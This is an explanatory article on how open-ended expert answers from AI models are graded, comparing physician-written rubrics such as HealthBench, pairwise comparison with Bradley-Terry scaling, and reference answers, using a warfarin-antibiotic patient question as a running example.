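# Grading open-ended expert answers with rubrics, pairwise comparison and reference answers

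## How open-ended answers are graded

An open-ended question has many acceptable answers. Most questions that patients ask doctors are open-ended, and so is a client's request for a memo on a contract. AI models now write long answers to such questions, and developers, hospitals and researchers need a way to tell good answers from bad ones. They mostly use a second AI model, called a *model grader* (also an LLM judge, autograder or autorater), which takes an answer and returns a score or a preference. Whoever sets up the grading has to decide what to give the grader along with the answer: a list of criteria, a rival answer, an expert's answer, or some combination of these.

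Suppose a patient takes warfarin, a drug that keeps blood from clotting. Her doctor prescribes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, and she asks an AI model whether she needs to do anything about it. She does, because the antibiotic inhibits CYP2C9, the main enzyme that breaks down warfarin, so her usual dose now has a stronger effect, as the Indian clinical guideline *Follow-up and management of valvular heart disease patients with prosthetic valve* explains. Doctors track this effect with the INR, a blood test whose result rises as clotting slows. The risk of serious bleeding increases above 3.5, according to the review *Warfarin and Antibiotics*, and the antibiotic's FDA label (the prescribing text that the US drug regulator approves) includes an instruction to monitor the INR in patients on warfarin. A good reply has to explain most of this in words she can understand.

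### Answer keys and word overlap

The easiest way to test a model on her problem would be to turn it into a four-option exam question and mark the chosen letter against a key. Medical tests of AI models have relied heavily on this format. But picking "check the INR early" from a list is easier than thinking of it. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve models the same 2,576 exam questions with and without the options. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them. Every model lost roughly 24 points or more, and two models specialised for medicine lost the most. *ROUNDS* (2026) reports a smaller drop, from 76.9% to 57.0%, for seven models that had to name a diagnosis.

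Some of that 31-point drop is probably an artefact of removing the options from questions that depend on them. One exam question reads "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", and without the options, nobody could tell which true statement is in the answer key. But the average drop was still about 28 points on MedBullets, where the questions are about the diagnosis or next step in a patient case and usually make sense without options.

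Lower scores do not necessarily change how models rank. In *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about hospital discharge summaries, 23 models ranked in nearly the same order with answer options as without them. Multiple choice may therefore be enough for choosing the best of several models, but it is not enough for a hospital that wants to know whether the answers are fit to show to patients, because clinical work often requires people to find and formulate the information themselves, as *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) points out.

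Older software grades free text by counting the words it shares with an expert's reference answer. BLEU is roughly the share of words and short phrases in the graded answer that also occur in the reference, and ROUGE is the share of those in the reference that also occur in the graded answer. Suppose the reference is "Do not stop taking warfarin and get an INR check this week." The reply "Stop taking warfarin and get an INR check this week" contains ten of those twelve words, a ROUGE recall of 83%, but could endanger the patient. "Keep on with your blood thinner, but have its effect tested within days" is sound advice and scores zero. *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (2025) describes the same two failures in clinical summaries, where a high ROUGE score can hide a missing critical finding and clinically identical statements can score very low.

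How closely automatic metrics match experts' ratings depends on the kind of text. *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) correlated several metrics with doctors' ratings of answers to patients' questions. On English questions about skin problems, single-word ROUGE had almost no relation to the ratings (a rank correlation of 0.05, where 1 would mean the same order), while Gemini 1.5 Pro as a model grader reached 0.42. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of meaning instead of the words themselves, reached 0.39. On a set of consumer health questions, it scored slightly higher than Gemini, 0.48 to 0.46. The model graders tested date from 2024, so current ones may well do better.

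Word-overlap metrics do better on scan reports than on replies to patients, probably because radiologists write to a fairly fixed form and vocabulary that such replies lack. *PETAR* (2025) reports correlations with physicians' ratings of 0.214 for BLEU and 0.471 for ROUGE. In *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026), the two metrics' correlations with clinicians' preferences were 0.53 to 0.56.

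### Why models do so much of the grading

A physician would spot the dangerous reply at once, but having physicians grade answers is slow and expensive. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), physicians took about ten minutes to score each AI-written summary of patient records. OpenAI's o3-mini scored each one in 22 seconds for about five cents. For a thousand summaries, that is about 167 hours of physicians' time, compared with about $50 of computing.

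The use of models as graders has spread fast. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 7 health studies with model graders from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. Experts still take part in these studies, but many now write the grading standard or check a sample of the model's verdicts, and the checking can be limited. Nananukul and Kejriwal used Claude Sonnet 5 to grade 30,912 free-text answers, and a veterinarian reviewed 50 of the verdicts and agreed with 49. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that 13 of 49 studies involved no human experts, and that the rest involved a median of three.

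In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models as judges on German hospital documents and concluded that the models could not safely replace an expert panel.

### One answer or two, with or without a reference

In *pointwise scoring*, the grader gives a single answer an absolute score. The score often comes from a *rubric*, a list of criteria usually weighted with points. For each *criterion*, such as "advises an early INR check", the grader judges whether the answer meets it or awards points for it. HealthBench, a benchmark built on physicians' criteria, uses this method. In *pairwise comparison*, the grader picks the better of two answers to the same question. A system's *win rate* is the share of comparisons it wins, with a tie usually counting as half a win.

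Pointwise scoring dominates in health research (42 of the 49 studies in the MedJUDGE review, against 7 for pairwise comparison), and one likely reason is that it takes fewer gradings. Scoring ten systems on one question takes ten gradings, while comparing each system with every other takes 45, or 90 if the grader judges each pair in both orders. Comparing every candidate with one fixed answer, called an *anchor*, brings the number back down to ten. Any answer can be the anchor, including one from last year's model. A *reference answer* is one that an expert wrote or approved and that serves as a standard. When the reference answer is the anchor, the method is called *reference-anchored comparison*. The best-known case is GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks.

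Graders can use a rubric when comparing two answers, and a reference answer when scoring a single one. In a second test, Croxford and colleagues gave the grader a patient's note, an AI-written list of the patient's diagnoses, an expert's list as a reference, and a rubric, and asked for scores for the AI's list alone. Pakull and colleagues had graders choose between two discharge summaries on named criteria such as completeness and organisation. So if comparison with a physician's answer beats a rubric in some experiment, the gain could come from having a second answer to look at, from dropping the criteria, or from the medical knowledge in the physician's text.

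### Essay marking and Thurstone's law

Schools argued about how to grade open-ended answers long before AI models existed. In *analytic* marking, a teacher adds up separate marks for qualities such as ideas, structure and spelling, while in *holistic* marking the teacher gives one mark for the whole essay. When the English county of Devon adopted holistic marking for its school entrance examination in 1939, four teachers read each essay and the examiners combined the teachers' marks. The word "rubric" used to mean a heading or an instruction on an exam paper. Its modern sense of a scoring guide took hold in education from the 1970s.

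Critics of analytic marking objected that the separate marks affect one another. A teacher who likes an essay's ideas tends to mark its spelling more generously, which psychologists call a halo effect. Critics also doubted that any short list of criteria could cover good writing. When researchers asked one group of college writing teachers for their criteria, the teachers listed 124. The weakness of holistic marking was that a student who received only a score, such as 3 out of 6, had very little idea what to improve. Holistic markers often used sample essays, called anchor papers, to set the scale.

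Comparison has a separate ancestor. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone argued that people discriminate between two things more reliably than they put a value on one thing by itself. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, a test of both methods on legal work, trace today's pairwise grading back to him. His law of comparative judgment turns choices into a scale. Each item has a true position $q$, and each time a judge looks at it the impression varies around that position with normally distributed noise. In the simplest version of the law, the noise is equally large for every item and independent between items, and

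$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \Phi(q_A - q_B),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the unit is the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions. If half the judges prefer A, the two items sit at the same point. If 84% do, A is one unit ahead, and at 98% it is about two. No judge ever has to name a number. The method does need some disagreement, though, because if every judge prefers A the formula puts it infinitely far ahead.

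### The warfarin reply, scored and compared

Suppose the AI model answers the patient like this: "Your new antibiotic can affect your warfarin. Ask your clinic for an INR blood test in the next few days, and keep taking your warfarin unless they tell you otherwise." A physician has written a rubric for the question, with a maximum of 20 points.

| Criterion | Points | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
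|---|---|---|---|
| Advises an early INR check | +8 | 8 | 8 |
| Explains the interaction | +6 | 0 | 6 |
| Asks about bleeding | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tells the patient to stop warfarin without medical advice | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **10/20** | **16/20** |

The score depends on how strictly the grader reads "can affect your warfarin". A strict grader gives the reply 50% because it doesn't say that the antibiotic makes warfarin stronger, while a lenient one gives it 80% because it mentions an interaction. Both readings are defensible.

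In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees this answer beside another, such as a physician's reply: "This antibiotic slows the breakdown of warfarin, so you could bleed more easily. Have you noticed any unusual bruising, or black stools? Please get your INR checked in the next few days, and don't stop the warfarin on your own." The grader will most likely pick the physician's reply, whichever way it would have decided the borderline 6 points, because that reply gives a fuller explanation and asks about bleeding.

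However, the comparison shows only that the AI's reply lost. An AI reply that told the patient to stop her warfarin would also have lost, even though the two replies are 8 points apart on the rubric. The result also depends on the other answer. If a physician in a hurry had written only "Get your INR checked this week", the same AI reply might have won.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

*Raw agreement* is the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. It can flatter them. Suppose two graders each mark 90 of 100 replies as safe. If they handed out those verdicts at random, they would still agree on about 82 replies (81 that both call safe and 1 that both call unsafe). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

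$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the agreement observed and $p_e$ the agreement to expect by chance. If the two graders actually agree on 90 replies, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Had each marked half the replies as safe, the same 90% agreement would give 0.80. By convention researchers call values above 0.6 "substantial" and above 0.8 "almost perfect".

Published studies show the same gap between percent agreement and kappa. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of answers to eye-care questions, a model grader and a senior ophthalmologist agreed on 89.5% of verdicts about accuracy, with a kappa of 0.788. They agreed on 73.3% of verdicts about completeness, but kappa was only 0.436. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement and a kappa of 0.852 for questions from surgical patients, where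 the physicians and the grader worked from the same explicit categories. For scores on a scale, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation* instead, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the graders. Croxford and colleagues found an intraclass correlation of 0.818 between o3-mini and their physicians.

*Rank correlation* measures how closely two orderings agree. Spearman's version runs from −1 (reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical). If physicians rank four replies A, B, C, D and a model grader ranks them B, A, C, D, the correlation is 0.8. Because only the order matters, a grader that gave every reply three points more than the physicians did would still get a 1.

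*Reliability* is the extent to which regrading an answer, by the same grader or a different one, gives the same result. *Validity* is the extent to which the grade reflects the quality it is meant to measure. A grader that gives the warfarin reply 16 points in all ten runs is reliable, but if it credits any sentence containing both "antibiotic" and "warfarin", the 6 points for the explanation don't reflect the quality of the explanation. Similarly, two graders that always pick the longer of two answers will agree on every pair, but they are measuring only length. Yang and colleagues point out that both rubrics and comparisons can be reliable without being valid. They add that professional work usually has no independent standard for checking either method, since each method amounts to its own definition of quality.

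## The case for scoring each expert criterion separately

A grader who gives a long answer one overall mark has to know what a good answer contains, check whether each part is there, and decide how much any gap matters. With a rubric, an expert decides in advance what the answer should contain and what each part is worth, so the grader only has to answer narrow questions, such as whether a reply tells the patient to get an INR check. A model that knows less medicine than the expert can often answer these questions, because the criterion already includes the medical knowledge needed.

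A rubric score doesn't depend on which other answers are available, so a hospital can set a minimum score and require every model to meet it. The list of missed criteria shows a developer what to fix. Experts write the rubric once, and anyone can then apply it to new models, paying only for the computing.

Splitting also makes some of the grader's mistakes cancel out. Suppose a rubric has $k$ equally weighted criteria, and the grader gets each one wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. The random error in the score then has a standard deviation of

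$$\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{k}}.$$

With an error rate of 10%, that is 30 percentage points for a single yes-or-no verdict and 9.5 points for ten criteria. But the mistakes also shift the average. An answer that deserves a share $p$ of the points will on average get

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = p + e(1-2p).$$

So an answer that deserves 80% averages 74%, and one that deserves 60% averages 58%. The better answer still comes out ahead, but both scores are too low and the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 16. Over many questions, even a fairly careless grader can rank systems correctly, while the absolute level needs an accurate one. (Independence is a generous assumption, too. A grader that misreads the answer will probably get several criteria wrong together.)

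### HealthBench

The best-known benchmark of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. Arora and colleagues (2025) assembled 5,000 conversations in which a patient or clinician asks a model for help. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, some of the conversations were synthetic, others came from people trying to make models fail, and OpenAI selected them for difficulty. A group of 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote 48,562 different criteria, about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria and accuracy for 33%, while the rest cover awareness of context, communication and following instructions.

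Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the UK AI Security Institute's version of the benchmark, gives the example of a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes who is about to start insulin and fears needles and low blood sugar. The rubric gives 5 points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles, and 4 for telling her to consult her healthcare provider about the dose. It subtracts 8 points for invented clinical information and 2 for an overly technical explanation.

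The grader receives the conversation, the model's answer and one criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. Then it starts afresh with the next criterion. A full run therefore takes more than 48,000 grader calls for each model tested. The score for one conversation is

$$s = \frac{\sum_i p_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0} p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Negative criteria describe faults, so "meeting" one costs points, and they don't count towards the maximum. An answer that does everything right gets 22/22. If it ignores the needles and invents a fact, it gets (22 − 6 − 8)/22, or 36%. An answer that explains why she needs insulin but does nothing else right, invents a fact and drowns her in jargon gets −5/22, or −23%.

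HealthBench includes negative scores for individual conversations when it computes a model's average, then clips that average to between 0 and 1. Clipping can hide how badly a weak model does. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, OpenAI published a score of exactly 0.0 for GPT-4o, whose average before clipping was probably negative.

The formula also lets strengths offset faults. An answer to the insulin question that earns all 22 points but contains an invented fact still gets 64%. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark, instead uses thresholds for each case. Every case has exactly 30 yes-or-no criteria, partly so that a threshold means the same from one case to the next. In a pilot, shorter lists missed core content and longer ones spread the grading over minor details (*ClinConsensus*, 2026).

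To validate the grader, Arora and colleagues compared its verdicts with physicians' verdicts on the same answers and criteria, using *macro F1*. The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that the physicians agree with and the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader also gives. Macro F1 averages this with the same score for "not met", so a grader can't do well by passing everything. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored about 0.71. If the physicians had judged half the criteria met and the grader had erred equally in both directions, this score would mean that it agreed with them 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This is a modest result for checks that are supposed to be easy, although physicians also disagreed with one another about many of them.

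### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI followed up with *HealthBench Professional*, by Hicks and colleagues, which tests answers to clinicians instead of the public. It covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. Becker's reported in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* that about a third of the examples come from physicians who were looking for weaknesses, and that the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. OpenAI picked 525 cases from 15,079 conversations, according to *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco's (2026) account of how their company's medical system did on the benchmark.

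The scoring changed in three ways. Specialists adjudicated the rubrics, whereas in the original only a subset, HealthBench Consensus, relied on criteria that at least two physicians had validated. GPT-5.4, set to low reasoning effort, replaced GPT-4.1 as the grader. And OpenAI introduced a correction for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a positive criterion. If $L$ is the length in characters,

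$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - 1.47 \times \frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

on a scale of 0 to 100. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points, and the models get no information about the penalty. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. GPT-5.5 wrote 3,818 characters on average and lost 5.4 points.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes length-adjusted scores on both benchmarks:

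| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57.0 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 64.7 |

The five models are 2.5 points apart on the original and 12.9 on the new version. OpenAI believes the original is close to a "noise ceiling", where better answers no longer earn noticeably better scores, and recommends the new version for the strongest models. Nie, Tang and colleagues (2026), an outside group, came to a similar view in *InclusionMed*. They ran eight models of very different strength on HealthBench and dropped it from their index because the standard deviation of the scores was no more than 4 points.

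### What the level and the breakdown are worth

On HealthBench Professional, physicians' own answers scored 43.7, against 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for doctors. The physicians had unlimited time and web access, as The Decoder noted in *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. On the original HealthBench, physicians working without AI scored 13%. A low score doesn't necessarily mean bad advice, because the score is the share of a list that an answer covers, and a good doctor may leave out much of the list. So a hospital can't treat a score of 60 as "safe enough" without first finding out what acceptable answers score on the same rubrics.

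Scores also depend on the grader. Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system got 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as the grader and 65.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. An earlier version got 58.5 with GPT-5 and 66.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The system runs on Gemini models, so self-preference could account for part of the gap. In 115 of the 525 cases the user asks a follow-up question, and the seemingly minor choice to pass only the last message to the system lowered its score by 5 to 6 points.

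Inspect Evals used a small, old model, GPT-4o mini, as the grader for the original HealthBench. OpenAI's o3 fell from 60% in the original paper to 50.5% (on a sample of 250 conversations), while GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 16% to 22%. On HealthBench Hard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 2% to 20.5%. These changes look a lot like the effect of random grading errors, which pull scores towards the middle, though not every model moved that way (GPT-4o stayed at 32%).

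The breakdown by criterion is a better-supported advantage. Nie and colleagues ran HealthBench Professional eight times per model and sorted the results by topic. All ten leading models did best on patient communication, with a median of 69.1. The medians for medical calculation and for safety and ethics were only 47.0 and 48.8. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 59.5 on medical understanding but 21.0 on safety and ethics, a weakness that a single overall score would hide. When the results were sorted by what each criterion assesses, most models were weakest at gathering information and asking for clarification. Some topics have few tasks, however. The whole *InclusionMed* collection, of which HealthBench Professional is about half, has only 32 tasks on patient communication and 34 on calculation.

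A developer can also sort pairwise results by topic and might find, for example, that a model loses most often on questions about safety. With a rubric, the developer can see which statements were missing from those answers.

### Rubrics that have to match a clinician's choice

A rubric is only useful if it captures what its author values. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) made testing for this part of writing each rubric. The study evaluated Hyperscribe, a program that turns recordings of patient visits into medical record entries. Twenty clinicians worked on 823 cases, 736 of them from real visits, with two clinicians to each case.

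The clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five AI-written notes, and picked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote the rubric, usually with about five weighted criteria. A model grader scored the best and worst notes three times each. The rubric passed if every score for the best note was higher than every score for the worst.

The clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 passed, and Shah and colleagues used 1,646 of those, two for each case. A rubric had to rank the preferred note above the rejected one to be included, so the fact that all 1,646 do this isn't evidence that rubrics generally do. The 53% pass rate is more informative, because it means that even with both notes in front of them, clinicians wrote many rubrics that failed to reproduce their own choice reliably. Sometimes the notes may have been too similar, as one reviewer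 described the task as finding "a distinction without meaningful difference".

For the rubrics that passed, the median gap between the best and worst notes was 82.9%, which is partly a result of the filter. Regrading a note usually gave the same score, with a median difference of zero and a mean of 1.5 points. The clinicians found it hardest to write criteria for treatment plans, patients' emotions and who had said what. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), a companion paper, one of these clinicians calls the rubrics "very generic and therefore not nuanced to some situations", referring mostly to treatment plans.

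The study is a good argument for reusing rubrics. Once the rubrics existed, Shah and colleagues graded ten notes per case from each of seven versions of Hyperscribe, without asking the clinicians for any more grading. The median score stayed at about 84% for four versions and rose to about 95% when the developers switched to newer models. A clinician took about 18 minutes to write a rubric, at a cost of $29.50, while OpenAI's o3 could write one for two cents.

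It is less clear whether the model's cheaper rubrics are as good as the clinicians'. Shah and colleagues used *Kendall's tau* to measure how similarly two rubrics ranked the ten notes for a case. A tau of 0.5 means that two rankings put three quarters of all pairs in the same order, if there are no ties. For the first four versions, the two clinicians' rubrics agreed more with each other (0.47 to 0.57) than with the model's (0.34 to 0.44). For the last three, the clinicians' rubrics agreed about as well with the model's (0.42 to 0.46) as with each other (0.38 to 0.43). But about two thirds of this change came from the clinicians' rubrics agreeing less with each other, probably because most of the later notes were good and hard to tell apart.

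Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, paid for the work and employed four of the authors. The method also depends on comparison, because the clinicians first compared whole notes, and a rubric counted as valid when it agreed with that comparison.

### Whether the grader needs the criteria

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested how much ability it takes to apply a standard someone else wrote. The test used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, on subjects from physics to Chinese. Two fairly cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered them at low, medium and high reasoning effort, producing six sets of answers. The same six configurations then graded every answer three times.

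Lin added two answer sheets as checks, one blank and one containing the official answers. With eight sheets, six judges, three rounds and 24 questions, there were 3,456 verdicts. The blank sheet got zero in all 432 gradings. The official answers averaged 99% of full marks on the 16 questions that had them, and 285 of 288 gradings gave them at least 90%. Judges that agree could still share the same error, and these checks rule out the crudest shared errors.

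The judges were nearly interchangeable. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while differences between the judges explained 0.2%. More reasoning effort raised GPT-5.6 Luna's own exam result from 79% to 93%, but it barely changed the marks either model gave as a judge. Stronger and more expensive judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave about the same marks.

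Lin then removed parts of the grading standard for 12 of the questions. Removing the criteria and point levels but keeping the official answer barely changed the intraclass correlation between judges (0.880 before, 0.888 after). Removing the official answer as well lowered the correlation to 0.628 and raised the marks by 7.4 percentage points. The marks still separated good answers from bad on a mathematics question, where a judge can work out the solution. On questions where a judge can only check an answer against the official one, the spread of marks shrank to about a third of its earlier size.

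This makes the paper's title misleading here. Lin uses "rubric" for the whole grading standard, including the official answer, and the official answer was the part that mattered. Taken at face value, the experiment supports giving the grader a reference answer more than giving it criteria.

There isn't enough evidence to apply this to HealthBench, though. An official answer to an exam question already contains everything the criteria require, so removing the criteria loses little. In HealthBench, the physicians' knowledge is in the criteria, and a grader without them would have to rely on its own medical knowledge. The comparison of spreads with and without criteria is also based on only the five questions where the answers differed much in quality. On the essays, which are closest to advice or a legal memo, the judges gave all six writers nearly the same marks, even with a 26-level scale.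 No human graded any of the answers, so nobody knows whether the essays were equally good.

The most direct challenge to splitting comes from the research organisation RAND. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of having a model score one answer at a time:

- *Single rubric*: the grader gets the rubric as a whole and gives a score.
- *List of items*: the grader works from an itemised list.
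- *Criteria decomposition*: the rubric becomes a tree of smaller criteria.
- *Metaprompting*: a model refines the rubric before the grading.
- *DSPy*: software searches for the best-performing prompt.

They tried these with five models on four sets of expert-graded answers: argumentative essays, two sets of biology tasks, and responses to harmful requests. They measured error as the average distance from the expert's score, as a share of the scale. The single rubric cut this error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders, or between about a third of a point and a full point on a scale from 1 to 5. Criteria decomposition consistently did worse than the simpler approaches. A list of items sometimes seemed to help small models or tasks with many criteria, but gave no consistent advantage.

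One plausible reason is that the sum of separate criterion scores matches an expert's overall score only if the weights are right too. Unlike a grader that sees one criterion at a time, a grader that sees the whole rubric can notice that one serious mistake ruins an otherwise complete answer, or that two criteria describe the same gap.

The finding doesn't yet show that HealthBench's approach is wrong. The smaller criteria in RAND's test seem to have come from a prompt, whereas physicians wrote HealthBench's for each conversation. At least some of the graders were models from the GPT-4.1 generation, which is now well over a year old. The winning method was also a rubric, so Dev and colleagues found that a written standard helps but splitting it into separate criteria doesn't, at least for predicting an expert's score. Their preferred method is also cheaper because it makes one grader call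 per answer, while HealthBench makes about ten.

### Reasons for a grade

*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of ways to grade legal answers, argues that a model grading method should not be chosen only by how well it predicts the marks a human would give. Under examination law, examiners must measure each answer against a standard they can state and be able to justify the result. A grader that always matched the human mark but gave no reasons would not meet this requirement.

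German law gives candidates a right to the essential reasons for their grade. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that seriously affect a person, and entitles people to an explanation of how such a decision was made. The EU's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, and duties such as logging and human oversight will apply to them from December 2027.

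Nagl calls grading *auditable* if outsiders can check the standard, its application to each answer, and the final decision. Rubrics do well here. In the warfarin example, the strict grader withheld 6 points because the reply didn't explain that the antibiotic strengthens warfarin. The developer can look up that verdict, point to the words "can affect your warfarin", and ask for the points. A grader could also explain in writing why a model lost a comparison, but nobody would have decided in advance what the explanation had to cover. In Nagl's ratings of eight grading methods, pairwise comparison fails on reasons, feedback and the examiner's control. He concedes that it did better than rubric scores in one legal test, which involved recovering the order of answers written at three levels of quality.

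The legal argument supports using criteria more than it supports scoring each one separately. German examiners don't have to justify every point, and they may depart from their own point scheme. A grader that reads the whole rubric at once could also list its reasons. Giving a reason for each criterion doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. If the grader quotes a passage, readers know where it looked, but they still have to judge whether the passage meets the criterion.

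Two rules of German examination law are hard to follow when grading with a fixed list of criteria. Examiners must not mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong because it differs from the expected one, and they must not punish the same error twice. Suppose a student decides early on that a contract is void, but the rubric assumes it is valid and four later criteria concern the duties under it. A grader that checks each criterion separately will fail the student on all four, even if everything the student wrote follows correctly from the first decision. A medical rubric has the same problem when a wrong diagnosis leads to a treatment plan that is wrong but consistent with the diagnosis.

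Nagl found no study that tested model graders on either rule. He proposes rubrics that give credit for arguments, include alternative paths, and judge later steps by the candidate's own earlier decision. He considers such graders ready for practice feedback and benchmarks. In exams that count, he wants the model only to propose a grade and the examiner to read every script and decide.

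## The case for comparing two answers directly

A grader using a fixed list of criteria can only reward what the list's author thought of in advance. A lawyer comparing two memos side by side doesn't have to define a good argument beforehand, so she can prefer the memo with an argument nobody expected.

People who favour comparison usually give two reasons. The older one, from Thurstone, is that relative judgments are more reliable than absolute ones. A doctor who marks the warfarin reply out of 20 must decide what a 16 looks like and apply that standard to every later reply. She doesn't need the standard to say which of two replies she would rather send. The other reason is that experts recognise qualities they can't list. Yang and colleagues give analytical depth, persuasive force and strategic judgment as examples from legal work. An experienced attorney can tell that a brief is persuasive,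 but a criterion such as "is persuasive, +5" gives the grader no help in deciding whether it is.

Thurstone's argument supports comparing answers, while the argument from unlisted qualities supports judging an answer as a whole, which a grader can also do by rating a single answer on a five-point scale.

### Checklists in surgical exams

Medical educators were already testing overall judgments of performance in the 1990s. In a practical exam called an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), trainee doctors work through a series of short stations while an examiner watches. The examiner can tick off steps on a checklist or give a *global rating* of the whole performance.

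In *Comparing the psychometric properties of checklists and global rating scales*, Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested both methods on 53 surgical residents, who each performed eight simulated operations. For each operation, one surgeon filled in a checklist and then gave a global rating, while a second surgeon gave only a global rating. Checklist scores explained 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeon's global rating raised this to 71%. Global ratings were also more consistent from one operation to the next, with a reliability of 0.85 to 0.89, compared with 0.79 for the checklists. Filling in a checklist first did not improve the global ratings.

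A smaller study of 20 residents, *Objective structured assessment of technical skill (OSATS) for surgical residents* (1997), had produced a similar result. Global ratings distinguished residents at different levels of training, but checklists did not. Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) reached the same conclusion about checklists in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. One plausible reason is that experienced doctors recognize the problem early and skip steps that beginners need, so they get fewer ticks.

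The conclusion that rating scales measure increasing expertise better than checklists became widely accepted, but later evidence has weakened it. Wood and Pugh (2019), in *Are rating scales really better than checklists for measuring increasing levels of expertise?*, pointed out that it rested mainly on two psychiatry stations. They looked at 27 stations that internal medicine residents took in their first four years. Ratings rose with training while checklist scores did not at only one station, and both rose equally at 13.

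So global ratings may suit surgery without being better in general. The precedent also provides little evidence about comparing answers directly, because an examiner who gives a global rating still scores one candidate on an absolute scale. It is closer to RAND's finding that model graders do better with a whole rubric than with separate criteria.

### From choices to a scale

A pile of choices is not yet a score. The usual way to get one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952. It works much like Thurstone's law, with a slightly different curve. Each answer $i$ has a strength $\theta_i$, and

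$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}.$$

A lead of 1 means winning 73% of comparisons, and a lead of 2 means winning 88%.

Graders might compare three replies to the warfarin patient: the physician's full reply (A), the AI model's reply (B) and the hurried "Get your INR checked this week" (C). If they judged each pair 30 times, A might beat B 20 to 10, B might beat C 20 to 10, and A might beat C 24 to 6. A would then have 44 wins, B 30 and C 16.

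Software fits the model by finding the strengths at which each answer's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Here they are 0.69 for A, 0 for B and −0.69 for C. Since $e^{0.69}$ is about 2 and $e^{-0.69}$ about 0.5, A should beat B with probability 2/(2 + 1), or 20 times in 30, and should beat C with probability 2/(2 + 0.5), or 24 times in 30.

If A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 2-to-1 favourite over C, the model multiplies the odds and makes A a 4-to-1 favourite over C, even if nobody has compared them. This lets graders skip many of the pairs, but it assumes that quality can be measured by a single number. Suppose graders preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 20 to 10, perhaps because they noticed a different feature in each pair. Every reply would then have 30 wins, and the model would rate all three as equal despite a clear preference in every pair.

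The scale also has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every strength changes none of the probabilities, so analysts set the level by convention, for instance by making the strengths sum to zero. The strengths alone therefore can't show whether any reply is fit to send.

### School essays and adaptive pairing

Comparison has a long record in essay marking. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays and reported a reliability of 0.97 for the resulting order. "Adaptive" means that the software chooses each new pair based on earlier results, so that judges mostly compare essays of similar quality. These comparisons provide more information than ones with an obvious winner.

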